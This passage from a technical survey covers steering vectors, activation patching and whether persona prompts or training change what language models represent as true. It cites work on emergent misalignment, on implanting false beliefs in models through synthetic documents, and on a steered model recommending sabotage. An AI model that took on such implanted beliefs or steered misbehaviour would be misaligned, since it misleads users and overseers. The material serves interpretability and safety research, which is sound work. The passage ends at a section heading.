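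To rule this out, researchers could sample many replies to a single question and compare those that show the trait with those that don't. The model's state before it replies is the same in every case, so the comparison has to use the words of the replies, and the vector then includes differences in wording. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) also avoids instructions. It runs the same prompts through a model before and after fine-tuning and averages the difference, so the vector contains everything the fine-tuning changed, including the subject of its data. No method isolates the trait completely, but each adds different unwanted parts, so a prompt that raises the projection on vectors from several methods gives much better evidence than one that raises it on a persona vector alone.

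### One vector for four tasks

Even a clean vector can have more than one meaning. The argument in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Hewitt, 2026) rests on two experiments with vectors trained by gradient descent. In the first, a single vector steers a model towards a different task at each of four strengths, and towards that task alone. One of the tasks is to write replies with negative sentiment. In the second, two vectors each steer for their own task, but their sum steers for a third, unrelated one.

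The results contradict the common assumptions that adding more of a vector intensifies the same property and that adding two vectors combines their properties. A toy example shows how both can fail. Let x be the amount added along a direction, and let σ turn negative numbers into 0 and leave positive ones unchanged. Suppose later layers compute a score for sadness, σ(x − 1) − 2σ(x − 2), and a score for rhyme, σ(x − 2). At x = 2, sadness is 1 and rhyme is 0. At x = 4, sadness is −1 and rhyme is 2. The direction is the same, but the neurons that respond to it have thresholds, and a larger x crosses more of them.

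One objection is that these vectors are artificial, since Hewitt trained them to behave this way, and that a direction found by comparing ordinary texts might behave better. Hewitt replies that an average of activations in thousands of dimensions is a strange object too, that trained vectors usually steer better, and that anyone who relies on the distinction should define what makes a vector natural. The reply is fair, but the experiments prove only that such vectors exist, not how common they are among the directions researchers normally use. Hewitt also accepts that some directions may really be linear.

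Steering tests of reactivation should add the same amount that the prompt adds. If the prompt raises a projection by 1.7 units, a behaviour that appears only after adding 10 units is weak evidence of what the prompt does.

### Which behaviours can be steered

The same method works well for some behaviours and badly for others. In *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024) warned that this is a particular problem for behaviours that a model does not normally produce, which matter most in a search for latent abilities. According to Bas and Novak's summary, the study found that many behaviours did not respond to steering at any layer or strength, and that some vectors had the opposite of the intended effect.

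Braun looked for the cause in the examples used to make each vector, using 36 sets of two-choice questions about an assistant's behaviour and personality. Steering was more reliable when the individual pairs of examples agreed on a direction. If two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1), their average is (3, 0), and each has a cosine of 0.95 with it. If they give (1, 3) and (1, −3), the average is (1, 0) and the cosines are only 0.32, so the average describes neither pair well. Steering was also more reliable when the positive and negative examples lay further apart along the vector relative to their spread. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) supports using such measures, because they closely tracked how well a method had recovered the true direction in an artificial setting where that direction was known.

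Braun also made vectors for the same behaviour from seven types of prompt. The vectors pointed in distinct directions but worked about equally well, and tended to succeed and fail on the same datasets. As with refusal, several directions can trigger the same behaviour. A prompt that causes no rise along one vector might therefore still cause a rise along another, and cancelling the rise along a single vector may leave other directions that can trigger the behaviour.

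Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, compared steering with prompting on 50 behaviours in Llama-3.1-8B. Their methods also list fine-tuning, but their results cover only steering and prompting. They built the steering vectors from five positive and five negative prompts per behaviour, added them at layer 15, and had GPT-4.1 score each reply from 0 to 100 for the target behaviour.

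| Type of behaviour | Steering | Prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Personality traits, such as extraversion | 90.8 | 87.9 |
| Undesirable AI behaviours, such as sycophancy | 71.3 | 69.4 |
| Character types, such as a pirate | 67.1 | 88.7 |
| Public figures, such as Marie Curie | 51.4 | 89.1 |

Results for a fifth group, style and formatting, varied widely. Bas and Novak conclude that steering changes a model's disposition but can't supply the knowledge needed for a particular identity. The results fit that conclusion, though they tried only one layer, and their judge may have given caricatures high scores. Steering also produced less coherent replies, with an average score of 49.3 compared with about 88 for prompting. These averages cover all trials, so excessive steering strengths may explain part of the gap. As steering strength increased, expression of the trait rose and then fell, while coherence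 fell throughout.

The low score for public figures does not mean that the model lacks the knowledge, because the same model scored 89.1 when a prompt named the person. A name in the prompt stays available to attention, so the model can look up different facts about Marie Curie as the reply goes on. A single vector adds the same thing at every token. Failure to steer is thus weak evidence that an ability is absent. Success in this study mostly concerns manner and attitude. (Vectors that raise accuracy on a task are a different case.)

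Bas and Novak also found that the size of the gap between positive and negative examples did not predict how well steering worked (r = −0.05). This need not conflict with Braun's results, because a large gap doesn't guarantee good separation. For example, two groups whose averages differ by 10 units overlap heavily if each is spread over 30 units.

### The theorem about unreachable states

*Steered LLM Activations are Non-Surjective* (Mishra, Khashabi and Liu, 2026) proves that almost surely no prompt can put a model into the state that steering creates. "Almost surely" means with probability 1 when the model's initial weights come from a continuous random distribution, as they do in practice.

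A model has a finite vocabulary and a maximum prompt length, so there are finitely many prompts, and they can produce only finitely many states at any given layer. The space of possible states is continuous, so the states that prompts can produce are isolated points in it. Adding a random vector to one of them will therefore give a state that no prompt can produce.

Steering vectors are not random, however. Researchers compute them from the same weights that produce the states, so in principle the push might always end on another of these points. To rule this out, Mishra and colleagues consider the squared distance between a steered state and the state from some other prompt, as a function of the model's weights Θ:

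g(Θ) = ‖h(other prompt) − (h(steered prompt) + v)‖²

All three terms on the right depend on Θ. If the model's neurons use smooth functions, g is real-analytic, meaning that a power series describes it exactly around every point. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set of weights that a random draw has probability 0 of hitting. One choice of weights for which g is not zero rules out the first case, and Mishra and colleagues construct one by setting most of the weights to zero.

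For example, suppose a model has a single weight θ, three prompts lead to the states θ, θ² and θ³, and the steering vector is θ³ − θ. Steering the second prompt gives θ² + θ³ − θ. This equals the first state only if θ is −2, 0 or 1, the second only if θ is −1, 0 or 1, and the third only if θ is 0 or 1. A random θ will be none of these four values, so the steered state will match none of the three prompts. But steering the first prompt gives θ³, which is the third prompt's state. To exclude this trivial case, the theorem requires at least two prompts on each side of the average.

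Mishra and colleagues extend the result to trained models by relying on *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025), which they say shows that a finite number of training steps preserves this kind of property. They also prove that if someone chooses a vector to make the states match at one token, the states will almost surely differ at the next.

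### The persona-vector experiment

Mishra and colleagues illustrated the theorem with three small models from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families, ten questions and an evil persona vector. They used an algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues that recovers a prompt from the internal states it produces in a model. The algorithm tries tokens from the vocabulary at the first position until one reproduces the recorded state, keeps that token, and moves on to the next position.

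The algorithm recovered the questions from ordinary states, but on steered states it failed at the first token for every question in every model. When the researchers instead accepted the nearest token at each position, they usually got the original question back, sometimes with small errors. For example, when asked how to get ahead at work, Llama normally advised setting clear goals, but under steering it recommended sabotage. The prompt recovered from the steered states was the same question, and it led to the ordinary advice.

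This search covers only prompts of the same length as the original. The most promising way to match an evil persona vector is to put an instruction to be evil before the question, which makes the prompt longer. The experiment shows that steering doesn't turn one short question into another, but few people would have expected it to. In further tests, which concerned safeguards, longer prompts that produced output similar to steering still left the models in different internal states than steering did.

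### Exact equality and closeness

The theorem's standard is very strict because a prompt must reproduce the steered model's internal state exactly. Nikolaou and colleagues proved that two different prompts also almost surely lead to different states. By the same standard, "Answer as a villain" cannot reproduce the internal state of "Reply as a villain", although both may lead to much the same behaviour for much the same reasons. Even a tiny difference counts. A steering vector a billion times weaker would almost surely produce a state that no prompt can, yet it would have no visible effect on the reply.

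A prompt can match the steered behaviour if it comes close enough to the steered state in the parts that later layers use. Mishra and colleagues leave the question of closeness to future work. They also note that their proof does not cover how real computers round numbers, though a Llama model with heavily rounded weights gave similar results.

Heyman and Vandeputte used a paraphrase of the prompt as a yardstick for steering. In the later layers, their trained replacement came closer to the prompted state than the paraphrase did, but vectors added at a single layer did much worse. They divided the distance between the steered and prompted states by the size of the prompt's own effect, so 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no better than leaving the model alone. At the layer where the single-layer vectors were added, the result was above 1, meaning that steering had moved the model further from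 the prompted state. In later layers it fell below 1, apparently because the model partly corrected the disturbance. Whether a steered state resembles a prompted one therefore depends heavily on how researchers made the vector.

Zhu and Zhu study the same question using the mathematics of attention. An attention head gives each earlier token a weight and a value, and outputs the weighted average of the values. Suppose the last token of a question has weight 1 and value 2, and a prompt token added after it has weight 3 and value 6. Their total weight is 4 and their weighted sum is 20. Without the prompt token, steering can give the question's last token weight 4 and value 5, which produces the same totals and therefore the same output from the head. Zhu and Zhu prove that a suitable steering vector exists if some change to the token's state can alter its weight without altering its value.

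This doesn't contradict the theorem about unreachable states, because the match concerns the output of one head, all other states stay fixed, and the vector depends on the particular prompt and text. The match may break when the state that reads from these tokens changes, but the error grows at most in proportion to that state's distance from the states where the match holds. In tests on a 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model, errors tended to grow with the number of prompt tokens or steered tokens. Zhu and Zhu do not claim that steering and prompting are equivalent across a whole model, but they report that the vectors they construct correlate highly with ordinary differences of averages. This suggests that the ordinary vectors capture part of what a prompt does to attention.

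Mishra and colleagues present their result as an objection to the belief-update view, in which examples and steering both shift the odds of a persona. They call the view a useful abstraction but hold that examples and steering are not equivalent as mechanisms. Both positions can be correct, because many different states can have the same odds. If later layers of a toy model read the log-odds from the first coordinate of its stream, the states (2, 0) and (2, 5) give the same odds even though they are far apart. The belief-update view would be wrong if prompted and steered states with the same odds led to different choices, but the theorem does not address whether they do.

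The theorem does rule out the common inference that if steering brings out a behaviour no known prompt elicits, an undiscovered prompt would elicit it. When a prompt has already produced the behaviour, the remaining question is which internal changes cause it. The third condition for reactivation tests this by cancelling the rise along v. But cancelling the rise is also steering, and it creates a state that no prompt produces, so if the behaviour stops, the cause could be the unusual state rather than the missing rise. The comparison with random directions guards against this error, as does inserting a state that the model reached without steering on a different prompt.

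## Tracing a prompted behaviour with activation patching

Activation patching starts from internal states the model reached by itself, whereas steering pushes it into states that no prompt produces. Researchers run the same question once with a persona prompt and once with a neutral one, copy part of the first run's internal state into the second, and measure how far the answer moves towards the persona's answer. Copying only the component along one direction tests whether the prompt works through that direction. Researchers dispute what such a test proves, because the resulting mixture of two states may still be one that never occurs naturally.

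### Measuring recovery

Patching traces only the difference between the two prompts, as Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching*. If the neutral run has no system prompt, the comparison also includes the effects of giving the model any description of itself. A description of an unrelated profession is a better baseline.

Researchers usually score the answer by its logit difference. A logit is the raw score that a model gives a token before converting the scores into probabilities. The effect of a patch is then

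recovery = (patched − neutral) / (persona − neutral)

A recovery of 0 means the patch had no effect, and 1 means it reproduced the persona's full effect. Values below 0 and above 1 are possible. The ratio is unreliable when the two prompts give nearly the same score.

Suppose the chatbot that talks like a sea captain is judging the false statement "An octopus has two hearts" (it has three). The score is the logit of "false" minus the logit of "true". It is −1 under a neutral prompt, so the chatbot accepts the statement, and 3 under the marine biologist prompt. The researchers copy the whole residual stream at the last token, after a middle layer, from the biologist run into the neutral run. The score rises to 2.2, so the patch recovers (2.2 + 1) / (3 + 1) = 0.8 of the difference between the two original scores.

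A high recovery value for a whole state isn't always informative. After the last layer, the state at the last token determines the next word, so copying it gives a recovery of 1 however the prompt works. The copied state may also carry the verdict "false" rather than the biologist's way of judging. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) copies from a second prompt that follows the same rule but contains different words, and a similar control helps here. For the chatbot, the researchers could copy from a biologist run on a true statement. If the answer about the octopus still moves towards "false", the state carries more than a verdict.

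A patch that merely damages the model may raise the logit difference by lowering the logit for "true", which the neutral run favours. Heimersheim and Nanda therefore recommend checking the two answers separately.

### Copying one direction

To patch along a direction v of length 1, researchers change only the projection onto it:

h_patched = h_neutral + (p_persona − p_neutral) v

Here p is the projection of each run's state onto v, and the patch changes only the neutral run's component along v. In the chatbot example, the projection on the sober-report direction was 0.4 by default and 2.1 under the biologist prompt, so the patch adds 1.7v. If the score rises from −1 to 1.8, recovery is 0.7, most of the 0.8 that patching the whole state recovered. If it rises only to −0.8, recovery is 0.05.

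If the prompt reactivates a surviving direction, a vector computed from the base model should account for most of the effect, and random directions should account for little. If the behaviour arises another way, the base-model vector should also account for little of the effect.

The choice of layer matters because, close to the output, a direction that simply favours the word "false" would recover the effect of any prompt that changes the answer. In the first few layers, however, the model may not have formed the direction being tested. *Steering at the Source* (2026) found that the direction of an evil persona vector changed sharply at one attention layer (layer 20 in a Qwen model and layer 14 in a Llama model) and then stayed constant.

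*Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) reports that prompts urging altruism raise a model's projection onto an altruism vector and that prompts urging self-interest lower it. This meets the second condition for reactivation, but it doesn't show that the rise in the projection causes the altruistic choices. In the empathy experiments of Ha and colleagues, about 97% of the shift lay outside the three empathy directions. This remainder was not just noise, since its five leading components accounted for 27–30% of its variation. Patching along the empathy directions and then along these five components would show which of them affect the replies.

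### Copying in and taking out

Copying a component into the neutral run tests whether it is sufficient for the behaviour. To test whether it is necessary, researchers start from the persona run and put the neutral value back:

loss = (persona − patched) / (persona − neutral)

For a single direction, this means cancelling the rise while leaving the prompt in place, which is the third condition for reactivation. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that neither test's result implies the other's. The table shows four invented cases for the octopus statement.

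| How the direction combines with the rest of the run | Neutral score | Direction copied in | Direction taken out | Persona score | Recovery | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects roughly add up | −1 | 1.8 | 0.6 | 3 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| The answer needs both | −1 | −1 | −1 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Either is enough | −1 | 3 | 3 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
| The prompt works by another route | −1 | −0.8 | 2.8 | 3 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

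Neither low recovery nor low loss alone therefore refutes reactivation. Recovery could be low because the biologist prompt both raises the sober-report direction and makes the model attend to the number in the statement, and neither change has an effect without the other. Loss could be low because a second mechanism can produce the same behaviour.

In the first row, the direction adds 2.8 to the score when the rest of the run is neutral and 2.4 when the rest comes from the persona run. Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026), in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?*, show that patching one place at a time generally can't reveal whether one part's effect depends on another part of the model. They tested for this by changing two parts of a well-studied mechanism in GPT-2 small. Altering the earlier part changed the later part's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the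 median run, so the two effects nearly added up. This may not hold for a persona prompt, which changes many parts of a model at once.

### Student identities and exam questions

In *Dissecting Persona-Driven Reasoning in Language Models via Activation Patching*, Poonia and Jain (2025) traced how a persona affects answers to multiple-choice questions. They gave two Llama 3.2 models (1 and 3 billion parameters) and a Qwen 2.5 model (1.5 billion) prompts such as "You are a good student", using 16 identities that were each one token long. The questions came from MMLU, a test with about 14,000 questions in 57 subjects. For each of ten pairs of identities, they selected the questions that a model got right under the first identity and wrong under the second, then copied component activations from the first run into the second. They scored the effect as the rise in the correct option's logit minus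 the average rise over all four options.

Each layer of these models contains an attention part and a block of neurons called an MLP. In the smaller Llama model, the MLPs of layers 1–3 and the attention parts of layers 9–11 had the largest effects for all ten pairs. Copying the first MLP's output at the identity word alone worked nearly as well as copying it at every position. The effect of patching that word faded quickly at later layers. The early MLPs affected the answer only through later layers. Poonia and Jain conclude that the early MLPs process the identity word's meaning and that the middle attention layers use the result to shape the answer. The larger Llama model gave similar results, but in Qwen, the layer 18 MLP and the first attention part also mattered.

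The design of the prompts partly explains the early part of this result. In most pairs, the two prompts differed in only one word, so every difference between the runs had to start at that word. Replacing the first MLP's output there is close to replacing the word itself.

The persona also had little effect on how well the models did. The smaller Llama model got 272 questions right only as a good student and 245 right only as a bad one, a net difference of 27 in about 14,000. On many of the selected questions, the model's top answers were probably so nearly tied that a slight change could tip the result either way. The experiment traces how an identity word influences such answers, but it gives little reason to think the word released an ability. Because Poonia and Jain patched whole components, their results don't show whether any single direction carried the effect.

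### Role prompts in search ranking

Role descriptions made a much larger difference in *How role-play shapes relevance judgment in zero-shot LLM rankers* (Wang, Qi et al., 2025), a study of search. A language model answered "Yes" or "No" to whether a document was relevant to a query. The prompt described the model as, for example, a reliable assistant that ranks passages accurately or a clumsy one that ranks them wrongly. Among the negative descriptions, changing three words moved Llama-3.1-8B's ranking quality between 0.094 and 0.555 on a scale from 0 to 1.

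The researchers used ten pairs of positive and negative descriptions, matched in token count, and 100 queries, each with one document. They copied states from the positive run into the negative run and measured how much of the positive run's result this recovered. In the lower layers, the states at the role words had the most effect. In the middle layers, the states at the task instruction had a moderate effect, and in the higher layers the state at the last token had the most effect. Mistral and Qwen models showed the same general sequence, though in Qwen the shift began only around layer 20.

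Patching the states at the query and the document had almost no effect at any layer. The pattern was much the same when Wang and colleagues moved the role description after the document, just before the instruction. The role cannot change the document's states in that order because the document comes first. The role therefore seems to change the readout, meaning how the model uses what it represents about the document.

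No single component accounted for much of the effect. Recovery from copying attention outputs ranged from −0.2 to 0.2, and copying MLP outputs made no notable difference. The best attention head recovered only 0.12, at the last token. But disabling even one of the leading heads could change the model's performance considerably. This resembles the case in which the answer depends on several parts together, but the copying and disabling results are not strictly comparable, because disabling a head removes everything it does, not only its response to the role.

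The negative descriptions also include an instruction to do the task badly. The adverb, such as "accurately" or "wrongly", had more influence than the adjective describing the assistant. So part of what Wang and colleagues traced is probably the model following an instruction to make mistakes, rather than a change in its competence.

### Longer personas and the last token

When two prompts have the same length, every position in one run has a counterpart in the other. A realistic persona description is usually longer than its neutral version, so the positions don't match. Researchers can instead patch only the last token of the prompt, but this can miss most of the persona's effect.

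Xu (2026), in *As X, Do Y*, tested this on Gemma-2-2B with detailed descriptions of personas such as a doctor, a chef and a software engineer. The neutral prompt asked for the same task "as a thoughtful person". Xu used KL divergence, which is 0 when predictions are identical, to measure how far the neutral run's predictions were from the persona run's over the first ten tokens of the reply. Without a patch, the median divergence was 3.05. Copying the persona run's true state at the last token, at layer 14, into the neutral run reduced it by about 13%, to 2.64. Inserting an estimate of the persona state at several layers at once did no better.

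Xu also tried the reverse, subtracting the persona's effect at that same place while leaving its description in the prompt. Words typical of the persona, such as "diagnosis" for the doctor, appeared in 16 of 24 replies without any intervention, in 15 after the subtraction, and in only 1 when Xu deleted the description.

The persona description mattered, but the state at the last token was neither sufficient nor necessary for the behaviour. Xu attributes this to the model attending to the description throughout its reply. If so, low recovery at the last token is weak evidence against a direction, because the direction could be active at the description's tokens or at each new token of the reply. A fairer test would use a neutral description with the same number of tokens and patch the direction at all these positions.

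### Backup components

Removing a component can make it look less important than it is. Given "When Mary and John went shopping, John handed a drink to", GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". Certain attention heads copy the name to the end of the sentence. When researchers disable one of them, backup heads that normally contribute little compensate in part. Heimersheim and Nanda cite an estimate that these backups replace about 70% of the lost effect. A component that normally adds 2 to the score would then seem to add only 0.6.

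Directions can also have backups, since refusal and several other behaviours respond to more than one direction. A prompt might therefore raise two directions when either is enough to produce the behaviour. Removing them one at a time would make neither seem to matter. Removing both together, or copying each one separately into a run without the prompt, would reveal their role.

### Dormant pathways

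Patching along a direction can also succeed for the wrong reason. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) illustrate the problem in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* using a tiny network that outputs its input. For an input x, its three hidden units hold (x, 0, x), and its output is twice the second unit plus the third. The output comes from the third unit alone, because the first isn't connected to the output and the second is dormant, meaning it could change the output but is always 0.

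We now copy from a run with input 5 into a run with input 1, along the direction (1, 1, 0)/√2. The hidden state is (5, 0, 5) in the first run and (1, 0, 1) in the second, and the patch changes the second to (3, 2, 1). The output is then 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, the same as for input 5. But the direction doesn't include the unit that normally carries the number. The patch took the difference between the runs in the disconnected unit and turned it into activity in the dormant one.

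Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. They trained two directions to switch the model's answer from "Mary" to "John" by changing how the model represents the order of the names. One direction was in the neurons of an MLP that contributes almost nothing to this task, and the other was in the residual stream just after that MLP. The table shows how much each patch reduced the model's preference for the correct name. At 100%, the preference is gone on average, and above 100%, the model prefers the wrong name.

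| What the patch copied | MLP neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| Whole state | −8% | 123.6% |
| Trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of the direction connected to later processing | 13.5% | 127.5% |

For the residual stream, the connected part is the part that the three main name-copying heads can read. Patching the MLP direction had a large effect, even though copying the whole MLP state did not shift the output in the intended way. Removing the direction's disconnected part eliminated most of that effect. The residual stream direction passed both checks. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random numbers, so finding one there is weak evidence about what the MLP had learned.

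Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) disagreed in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*. They regard such directions as facts about how a network represents information, and argue that the check for a disconnected part can also reject a genuine direction. In the tiny network, for example, the third unit's direction is (0, 0, 1). Removing its disconnected part leaves (0, 0.4, 0.2), and patching along that vector raises the output only from 1 to 1.8, 20% of the full effect.

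This figure depends on leaving the vector at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the vector to that length gives an output of 5, the full effect. But the suspect direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 also passes the check, because removing its disconnected part and rescaling it gives the same vector. The check cannot distinguish good directions from bad ones in this network, which has only one output. It is more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP outputs 768 numbers.

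Wu and colleagues' practical objections are stronger. Despite the MLP direction's 46.7%, patching it changed the answer in only 4.2% of cases, compared with 74.8% for the residual stream direction, so they consider it a failure to find anything. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this objection, arguing that several components often share a task and that three with this much influence would together change the answer. In a second experiment, on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues object that such a direction may just force one answer, and that researchers should train on many examples and test on others. In their own experiments, Wu and colleagues also found that the MLP carries hardly any information about the order of the names, while the residual stream carries a lot.

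For a persona prompt, the safest test is therefore to patch the residual stream along a direction that researchers fixed in advance and did not train to produce the behaviour. They should compare this with patching the whole state at the same place, use new questions, and measure how many answers change as well as how much the logits change.

Even an ordinary persona vector can create a dormant pathway, though. Suppose a pantomime pirate prompt moves the state from (0, 1) to (0, 4), where the first number is malice and the second is acting. The toy persona vector mixes the two equally, so copying the change along it into the neutral run gives (1.5, 2.5). If malice and acting both make language harsher, the patch recovers part of the prompt's effect through malice, which the prompt never raised. Repeating the test with vectors made by different methods would help reveal this error.

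## Whether role-play changes what a model treats as true

A language model prompted to answer as Aristotle will say that the Earth is at the centre of the universe. The model may still represent the statement as false and answer "true" because the character would, or the role may change which statements the model represents as true. For prompts and light fine-tuning, the evidence favours the first explanation. Some heavier forms of training do seem to change how the model represents truth, though how much depends on what truth probes measure.

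### Three views of the character

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing chatbots as playing roles, to avoid treating them as people. On their view, a chatbot plays the character that its prompt describes, and the conversation then extends or overwrites that description. They explain the strange behaviour of Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023 by noting that stories about love triangles are common, so when a conversation starts to resemble one, the chatbot plays the rejected lover. Their account is about behaviour and does not directly address activations. Still, an actor's lines are poor evidence of what the actor believes, so one would naturally expect a role to change the model's answers without changing the truth direction.

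Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026), in *The Persona Selection Model*, argue that a base model learns to simulate many characters because it can't predict a text well without modelling the people in it. In one of their examples, a base model continues a story in which Linda asks David for a job reference without knowing that he wants the same job. To write the next sentence, the model has to keep what Linda believes separate from what is true in the story. Post-training then refines one character, the Assistant. If this is right, a persona prompt selects a character the model can already simulate, and that character's beliefs should be somewhere in the activations, but they might not lie along the truth direction. Marks and colleagues also leave open whether the character explains everything an assistant does.

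The philosopher David Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models* (2025), distinguishes a model that only plays a role from one that has realized it. One way to test this is to check whether the model uses the character's opinions as it uses its ordinary knowledge. If it has realized the role, it should maintain those opinions when challenged and use them in further reasoning, and a probe should classify them as true. If it is only playing the role, it should express them when the role requires it and abandon them elsewhere.

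A forum experiment, *To what extent is Qwen3-32B predicting its persona?*, shows that training can tie a belief to a character. After training on documents of the form "Qwen3 believes X, even though X is false", the model acted as if X were true when its system prompt (the standing instructions before a conversation) called it Qwen3, but not otherwise. The effect was smaller for beliefs that would harm the user. When the same claim was in the prompt, without any training, the model acted as though Qwen3 believed X, but not as though X were true.

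### How deep a belief goes

Comparing such cases requires a test that goes beyond asking the model whether a statement is true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) built one in *Believe It or Not* by implanting 24 false facts in Llama 3.3 70B, one at a time. One was that bakers usually bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The researchers compared three methods: a system prompt, direct edits to the weights, and fine-tuning on 40,000 synthetic documents written as if the fact were true. To give prompting a fair chance, they had another model write 20 convincing prompts for each fact and kept the best.

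They define belief depth by three properties:

- Generality: the model uses the claim in related tasks, such as writing software for a smart oven or estimating a bakery's maintenance budget.
- Robustness: the model keeps to the claim when it has to reason from first principles or debate an opponent over four turns.
- Internal representation: probes find that the model's states for the claim resemble its states for true statements.

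Prompting did well on the first property and badly on the other two. Prompted models used the false fact when writing software and making estimates, but they often gave it up under pressure, and their internal states for it differed from those for real knowledge. Editing the weights did poorly on all three properties. Training on documents often succeeded on all three, except when the claim contradicted basic knowledge. A model trained to accept that gravity follows an inverse cube law used that law in physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

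A model that reasons from a false claim may only be following its prompt. Continuing to assert the claim when challenged is better evidence that the model treats it as true, although a model that never retracts anything would do the same.

### Fifteen characters from the past

*When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* (Sturgeon, Africa and Black, 2026) is the most detailed study of role-play and truth. The researchers used ten historical figures, including Charles Darwin, Marie Curie and Thucydides, and five general types, such as a Victorian spiritualist, as personas. For each persona, they had a model write 120 statements that are false today but that the persona would have accepted, such as "The luminiferous aether transmits light waves" for Darwin. Another 120 statements covered similar topics but were false in ways the persona would have recognised. If a persona raises the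 probe's score more for the first set than for the second, a general tendency to score falsehoods higher can't explain the difference, because both sets are false.

The researchers induced the personas in Llama 3.3 70B and a smaller Qwen model in four ways:

- a system prompt giving the character's identity, era, style and limits of knowledge;
- up to 32 questions and answers in the prompt that gave facts about the character's life without the name;
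- SFT on 300 answers written in character;
- character training, a longer procedure meant to build a personality into the weights.

For comparison, they studied emergent misalignment, in which training a model on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes it behave badly much more widely.

Llama answered every question about its identity in character when given the system prompt, and 98.4% of them after SFT. When given 32 biographical facts, it did so 50.4% of the time, because it identified famous people far more easily than obscure ones.

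The truth probe, trained on 800 true and 800 false statements of plain fact, read the residual stream at the last token of each test statement. The statement stood in the user's turn, so the model had not yet begun to answer. To compare models, the researchers rescaled the scores:

calibrated score = (score − average false score) / (average true score − average false score)

The average false statement then scores 0 and the average true statement scores 1. For example, if false statements average −2 and true ones average 3, a statement at −1 gets a calibrated score of 0.2. If training moves that statement to −0.75, its calibrated score rises to 0.25, a lift of 0.05.

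To measure behaviour, Sturgeon and colleagues adapted two of Slocum and colleagues' tests. In the first, they inserted a false claim as the model's own earlier reply and challenged it with "Are you sure? Many experts disagree." Another model then judged whether the response defended the claim. In the second, they replaced the challenge with a question whose answer depended on the claim. The table gives the results for Llama.

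| Training | Probe lift | Claims defended | Reasoning consistent with the claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT on a persona | 0.05 | 14.2% | 34.5% |
| Character training | 0.12 | 62.3% | 70.1% |
| Emergent misalignment | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

The rows are not strictly comparable. The first two use statements that people in the persona's era believed. In the last row, the lift covers statements that deny historical atrocities or praise those responsible, while the two behavioural figures cover 390 false statements on 13 subjects. The character-training lift is also measured relative to the matched falsehoods and at an earlier layer; at the layer used for emergent misalignment, it is 0.20. In Qwen, the three lifts came in the same order, at 0.04, 0.09 and 0.15.

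After SFT, Llama could write fluently as Darwin and still withdraw the claim about the aether when questioned. It often did so while staying in character, so losing the persona doesn't fully explain the retractions. The role still had an effect, since the model defended 14.2% of the falsehoods its character would have believed but only 0.5% of the matched falsehoods. It defended 64.9% of the statements that were true both in the character's time and now.

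### What a prompt does to the truth probe

Prompts had a similar effect on probe scores. When Llama took on a persona, scores fell for every kind of statement, probably in part because added text shifts the scores generally. They fell least for the falsehoods the persona would have believed. Sturgeon and colleagues call the difference between this drop and the drop for matched falsehoods the protection gap. In raw probe units, the gap at layer 56 of 80 was 0.86 for the system prompt, 0.46 for 32 biographical facts and 0.93 for SFT. The system prompt produced a positive gap for all 15 personas.

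Much of this may come from the historical setting rather than the particular character. At layer 30, biographical facts that matched the persona produced a gap of 0.88. A mix of facts about the other 14 personas produced a gap of 0.67, and neutral encyclopedia-style facts produced one of about 0.35. In Qwen, only the matching facts produced a positive gap. But when the researchers measured all the methods in Qwen on the calibrated scale, the system prompt's gap was 0.033, and it was positive for only nine of the 15 personas.

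The effect was also asymmetric, because prompts, biographical facts and SFT did not significantly lower the scores of modern truths that the character would have rejected, such as germ theory for someone who lived long before it. A persona prompt that gave the model a whole new worldview should have lowered them. This comparison is looser than the main one because the researchers could not match the topics as closely. Even so, the result fits a model that makes allowances for its character's errors better than one that has adopted the character's worldview.

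### Character training

Developers use character training to give an assistant a stable personality. RLHF Book's *Lecture 13* describes it as post-training that builds traits, values and manner into the weights, so they persist in every conversation. Sturgeon and colleagues used Open Character Training, a method that Maiya and colleagues published in 2025. It starts from a short constitution, which in Sturgeon's study described the persona's voice and worldview. A second model writes replies that follow the constitution, and the model being trained learns through DPO to prefer those replies to its own out-of-character ones. That model then trains on descriptions of itself that it wrote in character.

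The result comes closer to what Chalmers calls realizing a role. Llama defended 62% of the era's false beliefs but only 13.5% of the matched falsehoods, so it wasn't simply defending falsehoods in general. It also denied modern truths 37.5 percentage points more often than before the training, for all 15 personas. A probe retrained on the new model's activations gave lower scores to truths the era had rejected. Prompting and SFT did not produce this change.

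Measurements with the original probe did not confirm that last change. Character training had rotated the truth direction to an average cosine of 0.40 with the original, compared with 0.82 after SFT. The protection gap was 0.20 with the retrained probe but 0.04 with the original one. When the researchers kept the original direction but reset the 0 and 1 on its scale to the trained model's own averages, the gap rose to 0.39. This suggests that the original probe's low reading came mainly from an outdated scale, and that the model's states had moved along the old truth direction.

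The retrained probe could also have been detecting a difference in subject or style between the two sets of false statements. To check, Sturgeon and colleagues found the direction that best separated the sets and removed it from the activations. After this, 61% of the gap remained in Llama and 78% remained in Qwen.

### Emergent misalignment

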